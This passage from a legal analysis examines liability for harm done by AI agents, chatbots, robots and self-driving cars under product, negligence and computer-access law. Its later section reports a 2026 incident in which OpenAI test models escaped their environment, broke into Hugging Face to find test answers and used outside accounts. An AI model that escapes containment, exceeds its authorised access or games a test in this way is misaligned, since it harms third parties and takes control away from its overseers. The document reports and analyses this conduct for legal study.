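A business whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to everyone it could foreseeably hurt, including strangers. The victim therefore does not need a contract or special relationship with the business to sue when an agent's command injures someone or damages tangible property. The victim may also have a strict product liability claim against the companies that made or sold the machine.

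Suppose the warehouse robot crushes a courier's parked van. The courier can claim $15,000 for repairs, $2,000 for a rented van and $3,000 for deliveries missed before the rental arrived. If the robot had only blocked the loading dock, the economic loss rule would probably bar a claim for the same $3,000.

Strict product liability protects bystanders as well as buyers. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court extended this protection to foreseeable bystanders, as other states had, after a road grader backed into a pedestrian. It later held that companies that rent out products as a business are also strictly liable for defects. That could matter for robots, which many warehouses lease.

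### When software counts as a product

A robot arm is a product, but an agent that a company rents online and connects to someone else's robot might be a service, and strict liability generally does not cover services. Courts have typically considered software a service, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The European Union's new product liability directive, however, defines software as a product.

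The best-known American decision on AI applications is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, spent months talking with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In February 2024, he killed himself moments after one of them urged him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had supplied technology and later rehired the founders. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

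In the *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She accepted the usual rule that words and ideas are not products, but held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself. Garcia had alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product. The claimant in that case alleged that the app had distracted a driver, who then hit him.

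The line between design and content is not always clear. The conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, and the judge connected them to the design by reasoning that the design had made them possible. A claimant could make the same argument about almost anything a chatbot writes. This is less of a problem when an agent controls a machine, because a tool call doesn't convey an idea to anyone.

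Garcia's negligence claim survived too. Florida normally requires custody or control over a person before anyone has a duty to prevent that person's suicide, and the company had neither. The judge instead applied a broader Florida rule that a defendant has a duty when it can control an activity that creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others." That rule easily covers a company running robots around people. Foreseeability is harder to establish when someone else commits a crime. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer would probably make a similar argument about a robot that an attacker had hijacked through prompt injection.

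The judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true in making the ruling, so she never had to prove them. In July 2025 the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, the National Law Review notes. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The ruling therefore stands as one trial judge's view. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned at the time that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

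Other courts are divided on whether software is a product. In *K.G.M.*, a California case about social media addiction, the court held that the platforms were not products, and the product claims never reached the jury. The plaintiffs still won on negligence in March 2026. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that other California courts have ruled differently on the product question. Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes *Garcia* as part of a wider move toward asking how software functions rather than whether it is tangible.

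Several pending suits may test the question on chatbots:

- In February 2026, a California judge coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI, including one by the parents of a teenager, Adam Raine, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI has described ChatGPT in that litigation as a "software based service", and the National Law Review expects the dispute to reach appeals courts before the decade is out.
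- In April 2026, a federal judge let a wrongful death suit against OpenAI continue alongside the state cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a ruling about overlapping lawsuits, which left the product question open.
- In May 2026, Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot. It argues that the complaints about Gemini's design are really complaints about its output (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)).

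A win for the chatbot companies would not necessarily help a company whose model controls machines. Google's argument in particular depends on the difference between tangible products and intangible ideas.

### Defects, warnings and causation

Even when a machine counts as a product, the claimant still has to show what was wrong with it. A robot that received a corrupted copy of its software has a manufacturing defect, but if every copy of the model mistakes a person in dark clothing for empty floor, the robot has a design defect.

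Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), whether a design is defective depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Suppose a robot could be fitted with a separate sensor that stops it whenever a person comes close, which would add $2,000 to the price. Without the sensor, each robot has a 1 in 200 chance per year of causing a $150,000 injury. Over a five-year working life, the expected cost of injuries is 5 × 0.005 × $150,000, or $3,750 per robot. Because this is more than the sensor would add to the price, leaving it out makes the design defective, unless the sensor has a serious drawback, such as stopping the robot every few minutes for no reason.

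A case based on the sensor is also far easier to make than one based on the model. The visitor would need expensive experts and access to the developer's records to prove that the developer should have trained its model differently. An ordinary robotics engineer might be enough to prove that a sensor would have stopped the robot whatever command the model sent.

Florida courts instead ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California claimants can rely on either test. Few people have firm expectations about how a warehouse agent should handle a fallen pallet, but most would expect a robot not to drive into someone standing still.

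A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger, but the maker is liable only if an adequate warning would have made a difference. In Florida, as Judge Conway explained, a claimant who did not read the product's warnings, or who already knew of the danger, cannot blame the injury on a poor warning. Garcia met this requirement by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. A warehouse visitor never sees the robot's manual, so a court would have to ask what the warehouse company would have done with a better one. A maker that could reasonably have built a safer machine can't avoid liability just by giving a warning.

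Finally, the defect must have caused the injury. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's Autopilot system (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That finding would make it difficult to claim that Autopilot steered or braked badly. The family might still argue that a better design would have ignored the pedal or limited its effect.

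### Inferring a defect from the failure itself

When nobody can find the defect, a jury may still infer that the product was defective when sold. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement, which sets out this malfunction doctrine, allows the inference if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and, in the particular case, was not solely the result of something else. The doctrine typically applies to new products that fail in an obvious way, such as a car whose steering locks on the drive home from the dealer.

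Courts have applied the doctrine to software. In 2013, a federal judge in California considered a Georgia driver's claim that her Toyota Camry had accelerated by itself. Her experts found weaknesses in the throttle software but could not identify the precise error that caused her crash. The judge denied Toyota's request for judgment without a trial because a jury could infer a defect from the car's behavior and the other evidence.

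In 2005, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages during Roland Mracek's prostate operation, and the surgeons had to finish without it. Mracek sued the manufacturer over his later complications but offered no expert witness. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed. No one disputed the malfunction, but Mracek had no evidence that ruled out other explanations for it or connected it to his injuries.

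AI agents make it harder to rule out causes other than a product defect. A person who gives the same instruction twice may get two different actions, so a failed attempt to reproduce the accident proves little. Even if the product had no defect when sold, a later update by the developer, a bad instruction from the deployer, or an instruction planted by a stranger could have caused the accident. Good logs would settle many of these disputes, and a claimant who gets them has a much better chance of using the doctrine to infer a defect. Some scholars want a similar inference in negligence cases.

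The doctrine works best when one company sold the whole machine. If a robot, its model and its control software came from three different companies, a jury might reasonably infer that something in the system was defective but not know which part.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most important jury verdict so far on a machine that partly drives itself. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

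Neither victim was in the Tesla, which set the case apart from earlier Autopilot suits, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider two theories of defective design. One was that drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle, including the two-lane road where the crash happened. The other was that the car did too little to make sure its driver was watching the road. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden part of the system by pressing the accelerator.

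In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla (Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)). It set total compensation at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owes 33 percent, or about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

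Tesla asked for a judgment in its favor, a new trial or a smaller award. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

Tesla's allies have criticized the punitive award most heavily. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such damages, argues in a brief that punitive damages require fault close to criminal, but the case went to trial only on strict liability, which requires no fault. It adds that Autopilot met industry standards, and that a Florida appeals court had just rejected punitive damages on similar facts in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). It also calls the amount excessive. Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times compensation, so whether the award exceeds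 the limit may depend on which compensation figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's own $42.6 million share is about $128 million, well below the award, but three times the full $129 million is $387 million.

The business groups that joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's filing in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) ask the court to throw out the whole verdict. They say the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, since a whole industry can be careless. Even if Tesla defeats the punitive award, the $42.6 million in compensatory damages would remain unless the groups' argument succeeds.

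The jury's split is only a loose guide to cases about AI agents. Jurors assigned two-thirds of the blame to a driver who had agreed to watch the road and then looked away. A warehouse agent has no driver, so a jury assigning blame would have to choose among the companies that built it, installed it and used it.

Most suits of this kind end before a jury reaches a verdict. One concerned a Tesla Model S that hit a fire truck on a California freeway in February 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the car's driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Tesla then settled on confidential terms, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla also settled a case in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving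 system, according to the same report.

### Driverless cars and factory robots

A person injured by a fully self-driving car has to decide whether to base a claim on how the car drove or how it was designed. After a collision with one of General Motors' self-driving Chevrolet Bolts in San Francisco, the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson alleged that the car itself had driven negligently. GM accepted in its answer to the complaint that the car had to use reasonable care, but it settled in 2018, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent. Nilsson's approach is attractive because a jury can compare the car with a careful human driver without needing an expert on neural networks.

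In January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone at drop-off time. Even if the car reacted faster than any human could have, it might still be at fault for going 17 miles per hour past a line of parked cars with children nearby.

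Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued Waymo, alleging that one of its cars stopped where it should not have in San Francisco in February 2025 and that a passenger opened a door into her path, throwing her against a second Waymo. She alleges brain and spine injuries. Waymo cars have a system that is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists, and she says it failed. If her account is right, a court may have to divide fault between the passenger and Waymo, which decided where to stop and how to warn passengers.

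Industrial robots have been injuring people for much longer than driverless cars have, but most of the victims are employees, who are usually covered by workers' compensation. It pays for medical treatment and part of the lost wages, commonly two-thirds, with no need to prove fault. In return, employees generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. A warehouse worker who lost $50,000 in wages after being injured by a robot would receive roughly $33,000, subject to state limits, and nothing for pain.

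Workers' compensation ordinarily bars an injured worker from suing the employer for negligence, but the worker can still sue the robot's maker or installer. The insurer that paid the compensation can usually recover that money from any award. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC in 2025 for $51 million. He says that in July 2023 he was helping to take apart a FANUC robot when its arm suddenly released and knocked him unconscious. If Tesla was his employer, the bar would ordinarily apply to his negligence claim against Tesla but not to his claim against FANUC.

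### Dividing fault among several companies

A modern robot can easily involve four companies. One trains a general-purpose model, another makes the robot, an integrator connects the two and sells the finished system, and a deployer puts it to work. A victim will usually sue all of them and use the exchange of evidence before trial to find out who did what.

A victim bringing a strict liability claim would naturally sue the integrator. It sold the complete product, so it is liable for defects in the parts as well as in how it combined them. If it connected a language model to a robot arm with no independent limit on speed or force, the victim can propose adding such a limit as an obvious alternative design.

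Makers of component parts have more protection. The *Garcia* order sets out two ways they can be liable under Florida law, which follows the 1998 Restatement on this point. Either the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or its maker substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm.

A New York appeals court applied the rule in *Jones v. W+M Automation* (2006), where a robotic loader had hit a General Motors worker in the head. The court dismissed his claims against the equipment's suppliers because they had provided only nondefective component parts for a system that GM had assembled. The maker of a robot arm that exactly follows the model's commands would have a similar defense.

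The model developer's liability depends largely on how closely it worked with the integrator. In *Garcia*, Google could not have been a component maker merely because Character.AI used technology similar to Google's published work. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and supplied the specialized chips and cloud computing it ran on. Judge Conway thought this was enough at that stage, a view that is generous to claimants. She contrasted the case with a 2006 decision in which a car-seat maker had designed its seats with Saturn and was still not a substantial participant in making the car.

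AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the ruling as a sign that existing law can reach model developers without new doctrines. That seems right for a developer whose engineers help tune its model for a particular robot. A developer that offers the same model online to thousands of customers, and does not know about the robot, looks more like the supplier of a standard part. In that case, the victim would need to show a defect in the model itself, for example that it regularly ignored a command to stop.

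Deployers mostly use the product rather than sell it, so the usual claim against them is negligence. A deployer may be negligent if it chooses the system carelessly, trains its staff poorly, fails to keep people away from moving machines or ignores earlier near misses. Its conduct can also weaken the claims against everyone else. If the deployer switched off a safety sensor because it slowed down packing, the companies upstream will argue that they sold a safe robot and the deployer made it dangerous.

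### The injured visitor

The visitor in outcome (d) has the strongest claim among the people the warehouse agent harmed. Suppose the robot hits the visitor in a marked walkway. Medical bills are $30,000, lost wages are the $50,000 already mentioned, and a jury values the pain at $70,000, for a total of $150,000.

The warehouse company owed the visitor reasonable care as a guest on its premises. If a human employee had carelessly driven a forklift into the visitor, the company would have been liable even if its managers had done nothing wrong, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. An AI agent is not an employee, so the visitor will probably have to show that the company itself was careless. The lack of a barrier between the walkway and robots controlled by unsupervised software should be enough for a jury to find that it was.

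The visitor can sue the developer in both negligence and strict liability. This example assumes that the developer was also the integrator, meaning that it connected the agent to the robots. *Garcia* and *Brookes* suggest that the visitor can treat the agent as a product, because the complaint is about how it controlled a machine. The visitor can point to a design with the missing proximity sensor as the alternative design. If the logs show that the robot suddenly turned into the walkway without any instruction to do so, and no expert can explain why, the visitor may be able to rely on the malfunction doctrine. The robot's maker will probably escape liability if the robot only carried out the command it received.

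Suppose the jury awards the visitor $150,000 and puts 60 percent of the fault on the warehouse company and 40 percent on the developer. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the visitor collects $90,000 from the company and $60,000 from the developer, and loses the $60,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Some states instead let a victim collect the whole award from any at-fault defendant. In those states, the visitor could collect the full $150,000 from the company, which would then have to pursue the developer for its share.

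If the visitor had stepped over a rope to take a photograph and was 20 percent at fault, most states would reduce the award to $120,000. A few states still bar negligence claims by anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the injury, so a visitor there might have only the product claim. A visitor who was there on business for another employer could also receive workers' compensation from that employer's insurer, which would usually have a right to be repaid from the award.

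## Whether deleted data and disabled computers count as property damage

In outcome (c), the warehouse agent erased the supplier's database but injured none of its employees and broke none of its machines. The supplier spent $60,000 rebuilding its records and lost $200,000 in sales. If a database counts as property, the warehouse company owed the supplier the same reasonable care it owed the visitor, and the supplier can claim for lost business as well as for the rebuilding. If it doesn't, the whole loss is pure economic loss, and the economic loss rule will probably bar a negligence claim.

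In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), a factory could recover lost profit only where the loss followed from physical damage. Workmen carelessly cut the factory's power cable while it was melting steel. To save its furnace, the factory had to draw off the half-finished metal, which cost it £368 in damaged material and £400 in profit on that melt. It lost another £1,767 in profit on four melts that it had no power to start. The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 for the damaged metal and the £400 in profit lost because of that damage. It refused the £1,767 because that loss followed only from the power cut, so a factory with an empty furnace would have recovered nothing.

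American courts generally draw the same line between property damage and purely financial loss. Taking a company's computers offline for a day is like cutting the cable, while erasing its records is more like spoiling the metal, provided that records count as property that can be damaged.

### Arguments and rulings on data as property

A stored file is a physical pattern on a drive, and erasing the file changes the pattern. The Louisiana Supreme Court relied on the physical form of stored software in *South Central Bell v. Barthelemy* (1994), when it held that software was tangible property for tax purposes. Another argument compares files with paper. If the warehouse robot had burned the supplier's ledgers, it would clearly have damaged property, and the supplier needs its electronic records for the same reasons.

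In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court treated some electronic records like paper documents. The insurer Nationwide had ended its contract with an agent and taken back the computer it leased to him, which cut him off from his customer records and personal files. The court let him sue for conversion, the tort of wrongly taking control of someone's property, but limited its ruling to electronic records that were indistinguishable from printed documents. Conversion requires a deliberate act, so the case does not establish that a careless deletion is property damage.

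The main argument against counting deleted data as property damage is that a drive works as well after a deletion as it did before. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), customers had complained that AOL's software interfered with their computers, and AOL wanted its insurer to pay for its defense under a policy that covered physical damage to tangible property. The Fourth Circuit held that data and software were not tangible, and compared the problem to forgetting the combination to a lock, which makes the lock useless but does not damage it.

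A California appeals court reached a similar result in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), on facts close to the supplier's. An operator's mistake crashed an insurance agency's database, and the agency spent more than $50,000 restoring it and lost roughly $200,000 in income. Its policy covered only direct physical loss, and the court held that losing information did not qualify. A federal judge in Arizona had taken the opposite view in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), after a power cut wiped settings from a distributor's mainframes. The judge held that physical damage included loss of access, use and functionality.

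These insurance cases are useful but indirect guidance, because the judges were interpreting policies rather than deciding who owes a duty of care. Insurers have since rewritten the standard business liability policy to state that electronic data is not tangible property. That wording doesn't bind a court in a negligence case, but it may leave a business that is liable for wiping someone's data to pay from its own funds unless it bought separate cover.

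Few courts have ruled directly on this question in negligence cases. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a negligence claim by a Missouri pharmacy that had lost data when its computer system failed. However, the pharmacy had bought the system from the defendant, so the contract rule explains the result. The supplier's case is different because it did not buy the agent that erased its database.

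Indeterminate liability is a weaker objection here than it was in the gas leak litigation, because only the owner of the erased data would gain a claim. People further down the chain, such as the shop, would still have none. A single faulty agent might wipe thousands of databases, but courts allow injury claims over a defective tire even when it has hurt thousands of people. A better objection is that owners can protect themselves cheaply by keeping backups, though courts could address that by reducing the damages of owners who had none. The case for treating careless deletion as property damage is fairly strong, but few American courts have had to decide the question.

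A disabled computer is tangible, so the dispute is over whether it is damaged. If the agent corrupts the machine so badly that its owner must replace parts, it is. If a technician can fix it by reinstalling the software, a court might treat this as repairing damage, or might say that the owner only lost the use of the machine for a while. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), the Eighth Circuit held that a frozen computer fell within an insurance policy's cover for loss of use, which was separate from its cover for physical damage. That helped the policyholder, but the factory in *Spartan Steel* could not recover for loss of use without damage.

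Other legal systems have not clearly settled the question for businesses either. The English Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014) that a person cannot physically possess a database. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 lets courts recognize property in things that are neither physical objects nor legal claims, but it does not say that ordinary business data qualifies. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers some data loss.

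### Data breaches

Data-breach cases concern copying, which leaves the owner's files intact, so courts have argued less about property than about whether a business owes a duty of care to the people whose data it holds.

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system, and used some of them to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the employees sue in negligence even though their losses were purely financial. UPMC had required them to provide the information and then, they alleged, stored it without basic protections such as encryption. The court held that this conduct created a duty of care, and that Pennsylvania's economic loss rule bars only claims for breach of duties that come from a contract.

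The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result the same year in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*. Hackers had stolen data on about 2.4 million payment cards from a grocery chain in the Midwest. Banks replaced the cards, refunded customers and sued the chain. The court dismissed the claims because it predicted that the highest courts of Illinois and Missouri would reject them. The banks and the grocer had joined card networks whose contracts set how much a careless store would pay after a breach, and the court did not want to let the banks recover more through tort law.

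The decisions conflict on the scope of the economic loss rule, but the facts explain part of the difference. The banks had chosen to join a payment network with rules for sharing losses, while UPMC's employees had little ability to negotiate the hospital's cybersecurity when applying for their jobs. The *Schnuck* court also relied on an Illinois appeals court's view that businesses had no general duty to protect personal data. Another Illinois appeals panel recognized such a duty in *Flores v. Aon* (2023), after the legislature changed the state's data-protection statute.

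A person whose details an agent leaks therefore has a good claim in Pennsylvania against the business that collected those details. *Dittman* less clearly helps against an outsider whose agent broke in, since the outsider never asked anyone for their data. It helps the supplier even less, because the warehouse company did not collect the supplier's records or promise to look after them.

### Trespass to chattels

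A victim who can show that the interference was deliberate may not need to prove property damage in the ordinary sense. They may instead be able to sue for trespass to chattels, the tort of intentionally interfering with someone else's movable property. In *Thrifty-Tel*, the case about teenagers who broke into a telephone carrier's system, the California Court of Appeal accepted that sending electronic signals into a computer can be a trespass.

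*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) limits that idea. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employees over almost two years. Intel complained that its staff had wasted time on them. The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. The emails had not damaged Intel's computers or made them work worse, and the court held that distracting employees does not count as injuring a computer.

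An agent that erases files or takes a server out of service for a day should easily meet the harm requirement for trespass to chattels, which covers both impaired property and a substantial loss of use. Intent is the harder requirement. The defendant must mean to interfere with the property, but need not know that it belongs to someone else or mean any harm. A technician who deletes a rival's folder, mistakenly believing it is his own, has committed a trespass, but one who trips and spills coffee on the rival's server has not. An agent's mistaken delete command doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model selected the command but no person did.

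### Computer-access statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, also lets victims sue. It defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, so victims don't have to show that data is tangible property. A business that sues under the Act typically has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Revenue lost because service was interrupted counts, as does the cost of investigating and restoring data, so thirteen hours of an investigator's time at $400 an hour would be enough.

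Two restrictions matter more than the threshold. The Act expressly bars civil suits over negligently designed software, so a victim can't use it to sue a developer for building an agent carelessly. It also applies only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission or intentionally caused damage by sending it a command.

States have their own versions, and Delta's trespass claim against CrowdStrike relies on Georgia's. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act requires no minimum loss and covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But it applies only to people who act knowingly and without permission.

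### *Amazon v. Perplexity* and the user's permission

Both the user who sends an agent and the business whose computers it visits might have a say over whether it has permission. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for users with Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out and sued in November 2025. A helpful precedent for Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which, according to Mondaq, held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users willingly gave that party their passwords.

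On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She ruled that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had refused permission (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on August 4, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under either the federal or the California statute because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The decision dealt only with the temporary order, so Amazon can still pursue the lawsuit.

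The court held that Perplexity needed no permission because it was not the one entering the website. It did not really hold that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, and Amazon might still be able to ban the customers themselves. The reasoning also depends on how Comet works. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's own computer to Perplexity's servers, gets instructions back, and "cannot operate wholly independently." An agent that logs in from its developer's servers, with a password the user gave it, looks more like Power Ventures. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also treats the holding as limited to the facts presented.

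For harm caused by agents, the decision shifts attention from the developer to whoever gave the agent its task. This helps a developer whose customer misuses its agent, but is less useful to one that was running the agent itself.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including a research prototype it never meant to release. It had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrain hacking. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that nobody had told the models to attack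 Hugging Face.

The intruders reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They downloaded private code and data and left some of it publicly visible, according to Ritti's *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (2026).

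Hugging Face has not asked a court for compensation. It asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In August he said he had no plans to sue, though the CFAA gives victims two years to do so.

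On September 29, a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. LASST says OpenAI broke the state's computer-access statute, and it seeks an order against further intrusions but no damages (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. That argument is plausible because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

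In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

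California doesn't have to show that the agents damaged any property to prove public nuisance or unfair competition. But penalties go to the government, and an order requiring OpenAI to test its models more carefully would not compensate Hugging Face for replacing its credentials.

### Whose intent counts

If Hugging Face sued under a computer-access statute, it would have to show that someone knowingly or intentionally broke in. A company's intent is ordinarily that of its employees, and no OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the break-in. No court has decided how to determine intent when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

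LASST attributes the intent to OpenAI's staff, alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* provides some evidence for this. It says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

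Knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that they are inside Hugging Face. Tort law treats people as intending a result that they know is substantially certain to follow, even if they don't want it. But the Restatement (Third) of Torts suggests limiting this rule to harm that is certain to strike a particular victim or a small group in one place. Courts don't say that a construction company intends an injury just because it knows that someone will be injured during its next thousand projects. On that approach, OpenAI's record of escapes looks more like evidence of carelessness, or perhaps recklessness, than of intent.

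The accounts also differ on when OpenAI found out. The company said in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The later date would help OpenAI answer a claim that it knowingly broke in, but would strengthen a negligence case against it, because a careful company would have been watching.

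Another approach, proposed in the online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, is to ask whether the AI system had the required intent and, if so, attribute that intent to the company, as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. Similarly, an employer can already be liable for a trespass that a worker deliberately commits as part of the job. The models did pursue the test answers persistently, over many steps. But treating AI systems like employees would be a large change for a judge to make, particularly under a criminal statute, which courts usually read narrowly.

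California's AB 316 removes the autonomy defense, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, including knowledge where the statute requires it. *Amazon v. Perplexity* doesn't settle the matter either. If the person who sets the task is the one who accesses the computer, OpenAI looks like the user as well as the developer, because it set the test. But Perplexity's customers sent their assistant to Amazon, whereas nobody sent OpenAI's models to Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit's reading of California's statute also doesn't bind the state court hearing LASST's case.

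### What each Hugging Face cost would count as

Negligence does not require intent, and Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had chosen to test models for dangerous skills with safeguards off, so an escape was the obvious risk to guard against. Hugging Face's difficulty would be showing that negligence law covers the kind of loss it suffered.

| Cost | Kind of loss | Most promising claim |
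|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding compromised machines | Arguably property damage, because the machines were unsafe to use as the intruders left them | Negligence or trespass to chattels |
| New credentials, outside investigators and staff time | Probably pure economic loss | Computer-access statutes, if the access was intentional or knowing |
| Copied code and internal data | Loss of secrecy or control, with the originals intact | Copyright or trade-secret law |
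| Costs to customers whose datasets the agents accessed | Pure economic loss | Contract with Hugging Face, or negligence in states that follow *Dittman* |
| Costs to owners of the four other accounts | Probably pure economic loss, and perhaps small | State computer-access law, which may have no minimum loss |

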